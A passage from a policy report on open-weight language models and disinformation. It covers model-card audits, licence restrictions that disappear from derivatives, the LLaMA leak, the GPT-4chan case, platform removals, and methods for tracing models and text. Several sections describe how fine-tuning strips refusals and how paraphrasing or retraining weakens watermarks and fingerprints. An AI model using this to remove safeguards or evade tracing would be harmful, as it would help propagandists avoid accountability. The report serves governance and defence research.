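| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The safety figure is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words from a list based on American government guidance. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities counts as discussing weapons. This method counted 256 cards as discussing them, which is implausible. Even with such a loose test, disinformation was not among the three most common subjects. The third, bias, appeared in 183 cards, so at most 183 of the 500 contained "disinformation", "misinformation" or even "integrity".

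The study's comparison of developers is more reliable because it applied the same loose test to all of them. Safety content varied by developer, and cards from Meta and Google had more safety terms than those from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, which supplied about a fifth of the 500 models. A model's number of downloads predicted almost nothing about how much safety content its card had.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that popular models had longer cards. Among 66,909 models, the most-downloaded tenth had a median card of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the last result from Chae and colleagues, who compared popular models only with each other and counted safety terms instead of length. A card can also be long because it has many code examples, which were another feature of popular models. Of the 18 popular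 cards that Wu and colleagues read, 12 mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information software can read. For 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, they used a tool to turn each model's page into a "bill of materials", a standardised list of what went into the model. The lists included technical limitations for 16.74% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. Among text-generation models, they included a safety-risk assessment for 26% of those whose pages linked to a research paper and declared a dataset, compared with 5% of those whose pages did neither.

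The same tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Many cards have a section on intended use, so the tool evidently failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may have affected their results. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what an automated check would find than of what a patient reader would find.

Model cards can be hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and documents from five leading developers, and found usage information under 97 headings. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture and benchmark results. About 65% mentioned a safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, but often superficially.

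Earlier work had found the same lack of detail. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 265 documents that discussed ethics. Most outlined the risks only briefly, and the little advice on reducing them was too vague to act on.

### Why the figures differ

The share of models with some information on risk or safety is 2%, 10%, 65% or 75%, depending on the audit. Most of the spread comes from which models the researchers chose and what they counted as information.

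| Audit | Models examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 cards | A risk section with real content | 2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | A safety-risk field that software could extract | 10% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of varied types | Any mention of a safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular models | Any text on intended use, limits, risks or misuse | 12 of 18 |
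| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded | Safety-specific fields, found largely by keyword | 75% |

What an audit finds depends heavily on which models it covers. Hugging Face hosts huge numbers of experiments that almost nobody uses, and these make up most of any audit of the whole platform. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) shows the effect of selection in a close reading of only ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five from models then trending on the platform. Four of the praised cards included a risk assessment, but only two of the trending ones did.

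Audits of popular models are the better guide to what a typical user sees. Neglected models also matter for disinformation, since a propagandist can choose an obscure derivative because it never refuses. Nobody has audited the cards of uncensored models as a group.

All the audits measure whether a card contains certain information, not whether that information is true, so a developer could score well by describing tests that never took place.

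### Three cards compared

The cards of three well-known models show how much developers differ on disinformation and fine-tuning.

In its model card for Gemma 3, Google warns under "Misinformation and Misuse" that people can use language models to produce false or misleading text, and it refers readers to its guidance and list of prohibited uses. The warning would apply to any language model. Google does not report how often Gemma 3 writes false news on request, or how fine-tuning changes that. It does disclose that its safety tests used only English prompts, which is relevant given the Russian-language results in *Friend or Foe?*.

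OpenAI's full model card for gpt-oss contains the warning about fine-tuning and the results of OpenAI's own malicious fine-tuning, which did not cover disinformation. The model's page on Hugging Face, where people download it, is much shorter. It advertises fine-tuning as a feature and links to the full card, but doesn't repeat the warnings. An auditor who read only the Hugging Face page would therefore miss most of what OpenAI disclosed.

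The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B mainly explains the model's abilities and how to run it, and has no section on risks. Alibaba's usage policy forbids deception and misinformation, but Chae and colleagues found that Qwen's cards do not mention it. Qwen3-235B complied with most of the misinformation prompts in the NATO centre's test. A newsroom choosing a model would want to know this, but the card has no information of this kind.

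Of the three, OpenAI disclosed the most about fine-tuning and Google the most about disinformation. None of them reported what its model would write after someone had fine-tuned it for propaganda. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 shows that some Chinese developers write more about risk than Alibaba does.

### A card for models that others will change

Chae and colleagues argue that model cards for open-weight models have two main faults. In the safety sections, developers tend to warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested or when the safeguards failed. They also rarely disclose which other models shaped the new one. A developer may train a new model on text that a closed model wrote, or have another model grade its answers. The new model can pick up the other model's refusal patterns and political assumptions, and without disclosure, people who download it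 would not know where these came from.

Their remedy is a separate safety card, with a template that puts a model's origins ahead of its benchmark scores. The maker lists the base model and any others that supplied training data or feedback, explains who or what taught the model to refuse, and reports how the model responded to direct requests, role-play and gradual pressure. The maker also reports whether fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards and how much effort that takes. Anyone who modifies the model is supposed to test it again and update the card rather than copy the old one.

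They want developers to combine the model card with a standard acceptable use policy and a licence written for models, so that the three documents agree. At present, a warning can disappear the first time someone uploads a modified copy, so they also suggest that platforms attach information about a model's origins in a form that software can carry from one derivative to the next.

The template would improve on current cards, but its examples of subject-specific tests cover medicine, law and finance, self-harm and child safety. Apart from an item on correcting medical misinformation, it has nothing on false news, elections or impersonation, so a developer could complete every field without considering propaganda. The template is also long, and developers would probably skip its optional parts, as they do with Hugging Face's. Mamirov and colleagues attribute thin documentation partly to its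 cost and partly to developers facing few consequences for leaving things out.

### A worked example

Suppose a small media company fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters to write in the style of partisan news, and publishes the weights as Beacon-8B. The company's purpose could be legitimate, since opinion magazines have a house style too, but the model would also be useful to someone running a network of fake local newspapers. An informative model card might contain the following.

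| Item | What the card would state | What the maker could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The exact model and version, and that the company started from a derivative with weakened refusals | The derivative in between, by naming only the original |
| Data | 40,000 articles from 12 named outlets, 2020–2025, all in English; two outlets receive government funding | The funding, or the names of the outlets |
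| Changed refusals | Results for the base model and Beacon-8B on the same requests | The requests on which the results changed most |
| Misuse tests | How often each model adds a political slant to a neutral report; no tests in other languages or on human readers | Any test with an embarrassing result |
| Licence | The licence for Beacon-8B and any terms that carry over from the base model | The terms that carry over |

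The entry on refusals shows how much a result can depend on the choice of test. In a hypothetical test, the company gives both models 400 requests, half for false stories about named politicians and half for ordinary opinion columns.

| Requests | Base model refused | Beacon-8B refused |
|---|---|---|
| 200 for false stories | 84 (42%) | 10 (5%) |
| 200 for opinion columns | 4 (2%) | 2 (1%) |
| All 400 | 88 (22%) | 12 (3%) |

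The company could publish only the results for opinion columns and write, truthfully, that refusals had hardly changed. Readers would have no reason to suspect that the first 200 requests existed. It is also possible that the company never ran those requests and so does not know that anything changed.

The test for slant matters most to honest users. Suppose both models summarise 100 neutral agency reports, and the base model adds a political judgement to 3 of its summaries while Beacon-8B adds one to 21. A local paper that wanted a cheap summarising tool could then decide against Beacon-8B, or have an editor check every summary.

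Outsiders could discover some of these omissions. Anyone who knows the base model can download both models and repeat the refusal test. Specialists can often recognise a model's family from its weights, because fine-tuning changes them only slightly, though an intermediate derivative is harder to detect. The training data is hardest to check. If the company did not disclose the two government-funded outlets, Beacon-8B's articles might favour that government, which would be suspicious but would not prove what the model had been trained on.

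On Hugging Face today, the company could leave out nearly all of this without anyone noticing. Tens of thousands of makers have published model cards with the risk section blank. A platform could easily have software reject blank fields, but some people would fill them with nonsense. Erfan and colleagues found that 99.99% of their bills of materials described the model, but only 0.22% had a meaningful description.

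A real model that comes close to this example is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity published in early 2025. Perplexity fine-tuned it to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Its card names the base model, explains the political purpose and mentions a test with more than 1,000 examples. The card also describes the answers as unbiased, a claim that is much harder for readers to check than a refusal rate. Puhlfürß and colleagues included this card among their five trending cards.

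### If propagandists ignore the card

The main objection to relying on model card disclosures is that the people who cause the harm will not read the card, or will write a false one. Nothing suggests that a stronger warning would have stopped CopyCop's operators, who wanted a model without refusals. Someone who builds a model for propaganda has good reason to describe it as a writing assistant.

A detailed model card might even help propagandists. A reported refusal rate of 5% would attract them to a model as well as warn a newspaper about it. But this would help them only a little, because makers of uncensored models already advertise them as such, and an operator can find out in an afternoon what a model will write. Instructions for defeating safeguards would help more. The template by Chae and colleagues would have makers disclose the "most effective bypass method", which would save an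 attacker real work. A maker could instead publish how much effort the bypass took and send the method privately to the base model's developer and the hosting platform.

The usual reply is that cards are for other readers. Mitchell and colleagues had software developers, organisations choosing a model, policymakers and the people a model affects in mind, and Chae and colleagues likewise write for technically skilled users further down the chain. Each of these groups could use the information in a different way:

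- **Hosting platforms** could use an accurate base-model field to find the derivatives of a model that turns out to be dangerous.
- **Deployers** could avoid a model with a slant they did not want.
- **Auditors** could test a specific claim, such as a refusal rate, and hold the maker to it.

When Recorded Future tried to identify the model CopyCop used, it relied partly on a training cutoff listed in Meta's model card for Llama 3. The match was poor evidence, but the comparison would have been impossible without documented cutoffs.

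The reply is strongest for honest and careless makers, who probably account for most derivatives. It is weaker for anyone who intends to deceive, and it offers little to the victims. An accurate card doesn't help a politician who is the subject of a false story unless someone first identifies the model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* raises the related concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's output affects.

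Chae and colleagues also consider the objection that compulsory disclosure often fails. Nutrition labels and privacy notices cost money to produce, and many people never read them. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards have more expert readers. That is true of companies with a technical team, but less so of someone who picks a model from a list of popular downloads. They concede that makers may disclose selectively or publish impressive figures that have little to do with safety, so they propose outside audits and checks by platforms. The risk of being sued also gives honest developers a reason to be vague.

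Nobody has measured whether better model cards reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse rates across models with more and less complete documentation, but acknowledge that causation would be hard to establish. A careful developer may write a good card and also train better safeguards. The comparison would be even harder for disinformation, because investigators can rarely tell which model generated a text.

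## Licences, access gates and moderation on model platforms

A model card describes a model but doesn't restrict how people use it. Developers can set conditions in the licence or require people to request access before downloading the model. Hosting platforms can also remove models that break their rules. All of these measures applied in some form to the Llama models that CopyCop probably used, and none is known to have hindered it.

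### What use restrictions forbid

A traditional open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose. Some AI developers have added behavioural-use clauses, which allow people to use, change and share a model only if they avoid certain purposes. The best-known licences with these clauses are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), RAIL restrictions generally carry over to derivatives. Anyone who fine-tunes a model under a RAIL is supposed to attach the same restrictions to the result, as is anyone who later modifies it.

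*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that users lose an OpenRAIL licence if they use the model to predict criminality, for example, or to create realistic depictions of people or events without declaring them artificial. The second restriction would cover an unlabelled fake video of a politician. Hugging Face promoted OpenRAIL licences, and the share of its model repositories using them rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later.

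Meta and Google wrote their own terms. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3, which is part of the licence, forbids creating or promoting disinformation, generating fake online engagement, impersonating people without permission and passing off the model's output as human writing. CopyCop's imitation newspapers would break several of these rules. Google's policy for Gemma 3 forbids content intended to misinform or mislead, including machine-written text presented as human work. Both companies require anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the restrictions.

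Other developers' restrictions are more unusual or vaguer. The licence for Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, forbids using it to harm "living beings in any way". Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, came with a licence written only in Chinese that requires users to obey Chinese law. A journalist abroad who used Baichuan 2 to write about Chinese politics could arguably break the terms, even if they couldn't read Chinese.

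Several leading developers publish models under licences without use restrictions. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits almost any use. Alibaba uses the same licence for most Qwen models, although it also has a separate usage policy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that this kind of licence lets a government run gpt-oss on a classified network without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI. By January 2026, most of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive licences, though one snapshot cannot show a trend. A propagandist can therefore now choose a capable model whose licence does not prohibit propaganda.

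### Why developers can rarely enforce them

The two obvious legal claims a developer could bring against a propagandist are copyright infringement and breach of contract. Copyright would be more useful because it applies to everyone who copies a work, whether or not they agreed to any terms. Open-source licences rely on it, and American courts accept that it protects source code. But copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights are set by an automated training process. Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the question.

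A contract does not depend on copyright, but it binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose Meta supplies a model to someone who accepts the licence, removes the model's refusals and uploads the result without the terms. Meta may have a claim against that person for breach of contract, but it has no contract with a propagandist who downloads the new version without ever seeing Meta's terms.

Even people who download from the original page may not have agreed to any terms. American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked from the bookseller's site, because he had no real notice of them. A usage policy on a developer's website is even less likely to bind users if the model card doesn't mention it.

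A use policy can also contradict the licence. Alibaba's policy forbids deception, but Apache 2.0 gives Qwen's users broad rights without that condition. A user accused of breaking the policy could reply that the licence already granted permission. If Alibaba added restrictions to the licence, it could no longer call it open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out limits on fields of use.

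Even a valid claim for breach of licence would be hard to pursue, because the developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, and whoever breaks the terms may be anonymous or living in Moscow. Use restrictions have more effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but these companies are the least likely to run fake newspapers. The restrictions also give a hosting platform a reason to remove a derivative model without a lawsuit.

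### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

A platform can enforce a restriction only if it can tell that the restriction applies. Xu, Ye and colleagues examined whether this is possible on Hugging Face in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026). They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with use restrictions, following each line of descent for up to ten steps.

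The share of descendants whose page or licence file still showed a restriction fell by half about every 1.31 steps of descent. Somebody has to copy the licence by hand when a model is fine-tuned, whereas the model's abilities carry over automatically.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public evidence was good enough to decide whether a restriction applied. It was sufficient for 38% of models one step from the original, for somewhat more than half at some of the next few steps, and for only 9% at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the share has fallen below 20% by then. The figure for the first step is more relevant to disinformation because an uncensored model is often a direct derivative of a well-known one. A platform that checked such a model's licence would, more often than not, lack the evidence to decide whether a restriction applied.

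Merged models also sometimes lack the licence restrictions of their parents. A permissive licence is slightly more common when a restricted model is merged with an unrestricted one than when all the parents are restricted (6.6% against 4.5%), though the age of the models may explain part of the difference.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues followed Python software packages, whose licences also became less restrictive over the first two steps but then levelled off. A program normally lists the packages it depends on in a machine-readable form, so others can trace them. The comparison is loose because the measure for packages was how restrictive each licence was, whereas for models it was whether any restriction was visible.

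Licence information also gets lost between datasets, models and applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 39% of them, an upstream component had an unknown licence but the downstream product had a definite one. Among chains where every licence was known, 37.5% dropped at least one kind of obligation. Someone who reads "free for any use" on a model's page therefore cannot be sure it is true.

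Xu and colleagues simulated some remedies. If Hugging Face made derivatives inherit their parents' restrictions, the horizon would not move until it enforced the rule on well over half of the models with missing information, because many of those models have no ancestor with a clear licence. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. At 75% enforcement, this moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, though the results varied widely.

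That simulation treated a model as restricted when nobody could establish its ancestors' terms. If a real platform did this, its records would be complete but sometimes wrong, and it could impose restrictions that no developer had asked for. Xu and colleagues also stress that they measured what the public can see, not what the law requires. An obligation may still apply when it no longer appears on the model's page, and one that does appear may be unenforceable.

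### Access gates and the LLaMA leak

An access gate sets conditions that people must meet before they can download a model. On Hugging Face, a developer can require them to accept the licence and share the contact details on their account. The developer can also ask for more information and approve each request by hand. An ordinary gate checks that someone has an account and has clicked to agree. The click makes the agreement easier to enforce than a link to the licence would, but the gate does not establish who the person is or what they plan to do.

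Meta tried a stricter gate in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model. It offered the weights, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, for non-commercial research. Applicants had to identify themselves, and Meta decided case by case whether to approve people from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Within about a week, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so no single host could remove the weights.

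Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, the code-sharing platform. Meta sent copyright notices, and GitHub took down a program that fetched the leaked files, but the files kept circulating. Programmers were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In July, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its terms, including businesses.

An access gate for researchers is fragile because a single leak defeats it. Suppose each approved person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With 100 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 1,000, it is 63%. Meta could probably have kept LLaMA within a few trusted laboratories for longer, but a leak was likely once access was broad enough to serve the research community.

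No documented influence operation is known to have used the leaked files. This is weak evidence about the harm a leak could do, because a fine-tuned LLaMA was hard to use at the time and ChatGPT was already available.

Access gates keep out people who will not bother to register, give the developer a list of users to warn about a fault, and create a record that each user accepted the terms. They can also delay wider access by days or weeks, which is most useful during a staged release. But a gate applies only to the page where the developer put it. An approved user can upload an uncensored derivative without a gate, and everyone who downloads that version avoids the original gate.

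### The GPT-4chan case

Once weights are public, the hosting platform has more influence than the developer over how easily people find them. In summer 2022, Hugging Face had to decide how to use that influence when it had no rules yet on which models people could share.

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on a published collection of over 130 million posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The board is notorious for racism and far-right extremism. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and connected it to a bot that posted anonymously on /pol/ more than 30,000 times before he shut it down. He described the experiment as a prank in a video subtitled "This is the Worst AI Ever".

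Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in their browser. A graduate student tested it four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence that the student thought was about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews and the Rothschild family. Prominent researchers objected that the model was likely to cause harm, and that it was unethical to deploy a bot among people who had not agreed to take part.

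Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion on the model's page. He called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher explained its limits and problems more fully and switched off the features that let people run it without technical skill. After further discussion, staff blocked access completely.

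One user's objection that "a model is a tool" has some merit, because researchers who build software to detect hate speech need examples of it, and GPT-4chan could generate as many as they wanted. But the browser demonstration helped these researchers much less than it helped people who wanted abuse on demand. Delangue's original conditions would have separated research from abuse better than the block did, although a researcher could still have shared the file.

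Hugging Face's block stopped a site with a large audience from offering the model to people who would never have made their own. It could not recall copies or undo the posts. GPT-J and the collection of posts also remained available, so anyone with enough computing power could have repeated the fine-tuning.

### Removals and the reasons for them

Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a platform can judge a model by: what its maker intended, how people have misused it, and what people could do with it. Intention is the easiest to check because makers often state it. For the other two, a platform needs staff who can investigate or foresee events outside it. GPT-4chan was an easy case by any of these standards, since its maker had advertised it as terrible and then misused it himself. An uncensored model with a bland description and no known misuse is much harder to judge.

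Hugging Face published a detailed policy in 2023, a year after GPT-4chan. Among other things, it restricts content that breaks "an applicable License". That year the company received a complaint about models that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Staff removed one of them because the licence for its underlying software prohibited religious and political activities. Hugging Face at first hid the details of the complaint, and later said the rights holder had made it. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure.

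404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that very similar models of Joe Biden stayed online, and that a Hugging Face co-founder had cited the company's ban on impersonation without consent, which would apply equally to Biden. Beijing had made a comparable request to GitHub in 2021, saying such software harmed China's honour, and GitHub apparently declined to remove the projects worldwide.

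The case shows a danger in asking platforms to enforce whatever a licence says. A platform that treats every licence as binding would have to enforce a clause against all political speech just as it would one against disinformation. Satire of a powerful politician is also the kind of speech a government would call disinformation. A platform could avoid much of this danger by enforcing only a short list of restrictions that it has itself chosen and explained.

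A removal from GitHub may not last. In 2019 the site took down copies of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs. Four years later, Gorwa and Veale still found copies there. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software. Security researchers protested that publishing such code was normal practice, and GitHub then settled on a narrower rule about attacks delivered through its own servers.

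### Current platform rules

None of the largest platforms bans uncensored language models as such. Hugging Face prohibits intentionally deceptive content, including disinformation and inauthentic behaviour, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Because the policy covers models as well as posts, a model advertised for writing fake news would presumably break it, but it is unclear whether one advertised only as "uncensored" does. Hugging Face hosts many models of the latter kind.

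Hugging Face's content policy gives staff a good deal of discretion. In *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Hugging Face moderate content outside the policy's listed categories as machine learning changes. The company can remove a model or suspend an account, and ConductAtlas also lists "unranking", a milder sanction that leaves the model online but less prominent.

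Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, but no comparable duty exists for disinformation. eSafety can act against Hugging Face if the company does nothing after learning that an account holder has not taken these steps.

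In April 2024, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) suggested banning projects designed to create disinformation or intimate images of people without their consent. During a 30-day public consultation, recorded in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, someone asked whether the ban would cover uncensored models. Staff replied that it generally would not cover models for research but would cover those specifically for disinformation. The rule then took effect, but GitHub has since moved away from it.

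GitHub's current rule, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, names large language models but no longer lists disinformation among its forbidden purposes, which are child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda and non-consensual intimate images. GitHub appears not to have explained the change. A separate page, *Misinformation and Disinformation*, forbids users to post harmful falsehoods but does not mention tools. GitHub has therefore lost its clearest ground for removing a program for running fake news sites, though such a program might still break another rule.

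ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting platform, operates under Chinese law, which requires online services to act against rumours and other prohibited content. This requirement covers far more political speech than Hugging Face's ban on deception. It also reflects the government's view of what is false, so it offers little protection against propaganda the government approves of.

Civitai specialises in models that generate images, so its rules matter for faked pictures and not for articles. It began with almost no moderation, then banned suggestive images of real people in 2023 and all models of real people in May 2025. Volunteers had been saving the models it deleted, and they built a website where anyone can find a copy by entering a deleted model's name or old address. 404 Media used the website to locate many of the copies on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to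 make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face had not banned the most prolific uploaders by the time of publication, even though one mentioned the archive project in their profile.

Platforms face little legal pressure to do more about deceptive models. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub reported 11 million to 12 million in 2023. Gorwa and Veale argue that counting users misses what is distinctive about model platforms, where a few thousand developers may download a model and each may use it to reach a large audience elsewhere.

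### How many uncensored models there are

Casper and colleagues estimate that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A more exact figure would be less meaningful than it seems, because people often upload one uncensored model in several compressed versions, each with its own page, while others give theirs a name that doesn't mention the change. Gpt-oss alone has hundreds of abliterated versions, which shows how quickly the total can grow.

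Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. One person may download the same model many times, and an automated system may do so thousands of times. In 2023 Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether Hugging Face's monthly figures counted downloads or automated requests. The figures also omit anyone who gets a copy from a friend or another website.

In 2026, CTC Sentinel, the journal of a counter-terrorism research centre at West Point, published a pilot test of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, and his team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Two of the models were uncensored versions that third parties had made and shared on mainstream platforms, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

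The ordinary models did not reliably refuse harmful requests. Across the whole test, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% gave the help after a warning. Compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Some open models did well, and Falcon3 ranked among the safest, alongside the closed model Claude. The test did not cover disinformation. Ordinary models refuse disinformation requests less often, so removing refusals probably makes less difference there.

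Hadley calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field, but he wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release, publish the results, and restrict or withhold any highly capable model whose safeguards can be removed. He says he knows of no major open release that came with such a test. He overlooks gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published the results of hostile fine-tuning, though only for biology and hacking.

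He also wants platforms and inference providers, the companies that run models for paying customers, to share responsibility. An inference provider could check who is using an uncensored model at scale and for what. This seems the more promising proposal for disinformation, since the provider could notice a customer requesting thousands of slanted articles a day. It would affect CopyCop only if the cost of a larger model pushed the operators to rent one.

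### Tracing a model or its text

Several techniques could help establish which model someone has uploaded or used. The simplest is a family tree built from what uploaders declare. Hugging Face shows a derivative's parent model if the derivative's page names it, and Xu and colleagues used such declarations for much of their map. Fine-tuning does not change a declaration, but the uploader can leave it out.

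Specialists can also work out which models descend from which by comparing their weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share a design, while a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and methods that arrange a group of models into a family tree. These comparisons should still work well after ordinary fine-tuning. They are likely to fail when someone trains a new model from scratch on another model's answers, because the two models' weights have no common starting point.

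A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before release. This may be a faint pattern spread across the weights, or a secret question to which only that model gives a particular odd answer. Anyone who knows the question can test a model through a chat window, without access to the weights. But the answer is a learned behaviour, like a refusal, so further training can weaken it. According to Casper and colleagues, designers struggle to make fingerprints both hard to notice and hard to remove.

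Text watermarks are meant to work when nobody has access to the model. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured halves before the model picks each word, and the software nudges the model towards the favoured half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be favoured, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely by chance.

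Text watermarking is largely ineffective for open-weight models, because users can turn off the code that biases word choice or fine-tune away a pattern the developer trained into the weights. Paraphrasing the text with another model also weakens the watermark.

| Method | What the investigator needs | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Declared family tree | An honest uploader | Unaffected |
| Comparison of weights | Both models' files | Usually still works |
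| Secret question | A way to send the model questions | May weaken or disappear |
| Text watermark in the software | The text and the key | Unaffected, but the user can switch it off |
| Text watermark in the weights | The text and the key | May weaken or disappear |

The most robust technique, comparing a model's files with those of known models, helps platforms more than people who investigate propaganda. Hugging Face has the files, so it could compare each new upload with known models and restore missing information about its parent and licence. An investigator looking at a CopyCop article has only the text, and the marks available for text are the easiest to avoid. Xu and colleagues suggest that platforms keep a register of derivatives that does not depend on uploaders, but the technology for embedding licence information in the weights is still at an early stage.

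### Copies elsewhere and the cost to research

Someone whose model is removed from one site can upload it to another. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading favourite models in case they were removed. Gorwa and Veale also list Shoggoth Systems, a service that let users share models directly with each other and had no content policy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that restricting access to open models moves the problem to less visible and less governed places instead of solving it.

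The argument that removed models remain available elsewhere is strongest for determined users. Dougan, who hosted his own models, could surely have found a file on another site. The argument is weaker for people who take whatever appears first in a search. Moving a model to an obscure site also removes it from the rankings, reviews and one-click tools that made it popular. No study has measured how much misuse a removal prevents, or how many users follow a deleted model to another site.

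Removals also affect people with good reasons to use these models. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, for example, needed an uncensored model to compare safeguards. When GitHub introduced its rule in 2024, it told the developer of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, to remove links to a site associated with intimate deepfakes. GitHub said it wanted the program to stay. The developer replied that a planned improvement would now go only to selected customers, so researchers could not use it to train detectors.

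A platform can limit that harm by matching its response to what a model is for. A blanket ban on uncensored models would affect many researchers and hobbyists, while an operation like CopyCop would have to do little more than search for another copy. A platform has much less reason to keep a model that its maker promotes for running fake news sites. For models between these extremes, it could leave the file available but stop recommending it and switch off the browser version, as Delangue first proposed for GPT-4chan. This would remove the easiest way for casual users to run the model, with very little effect on researchers.
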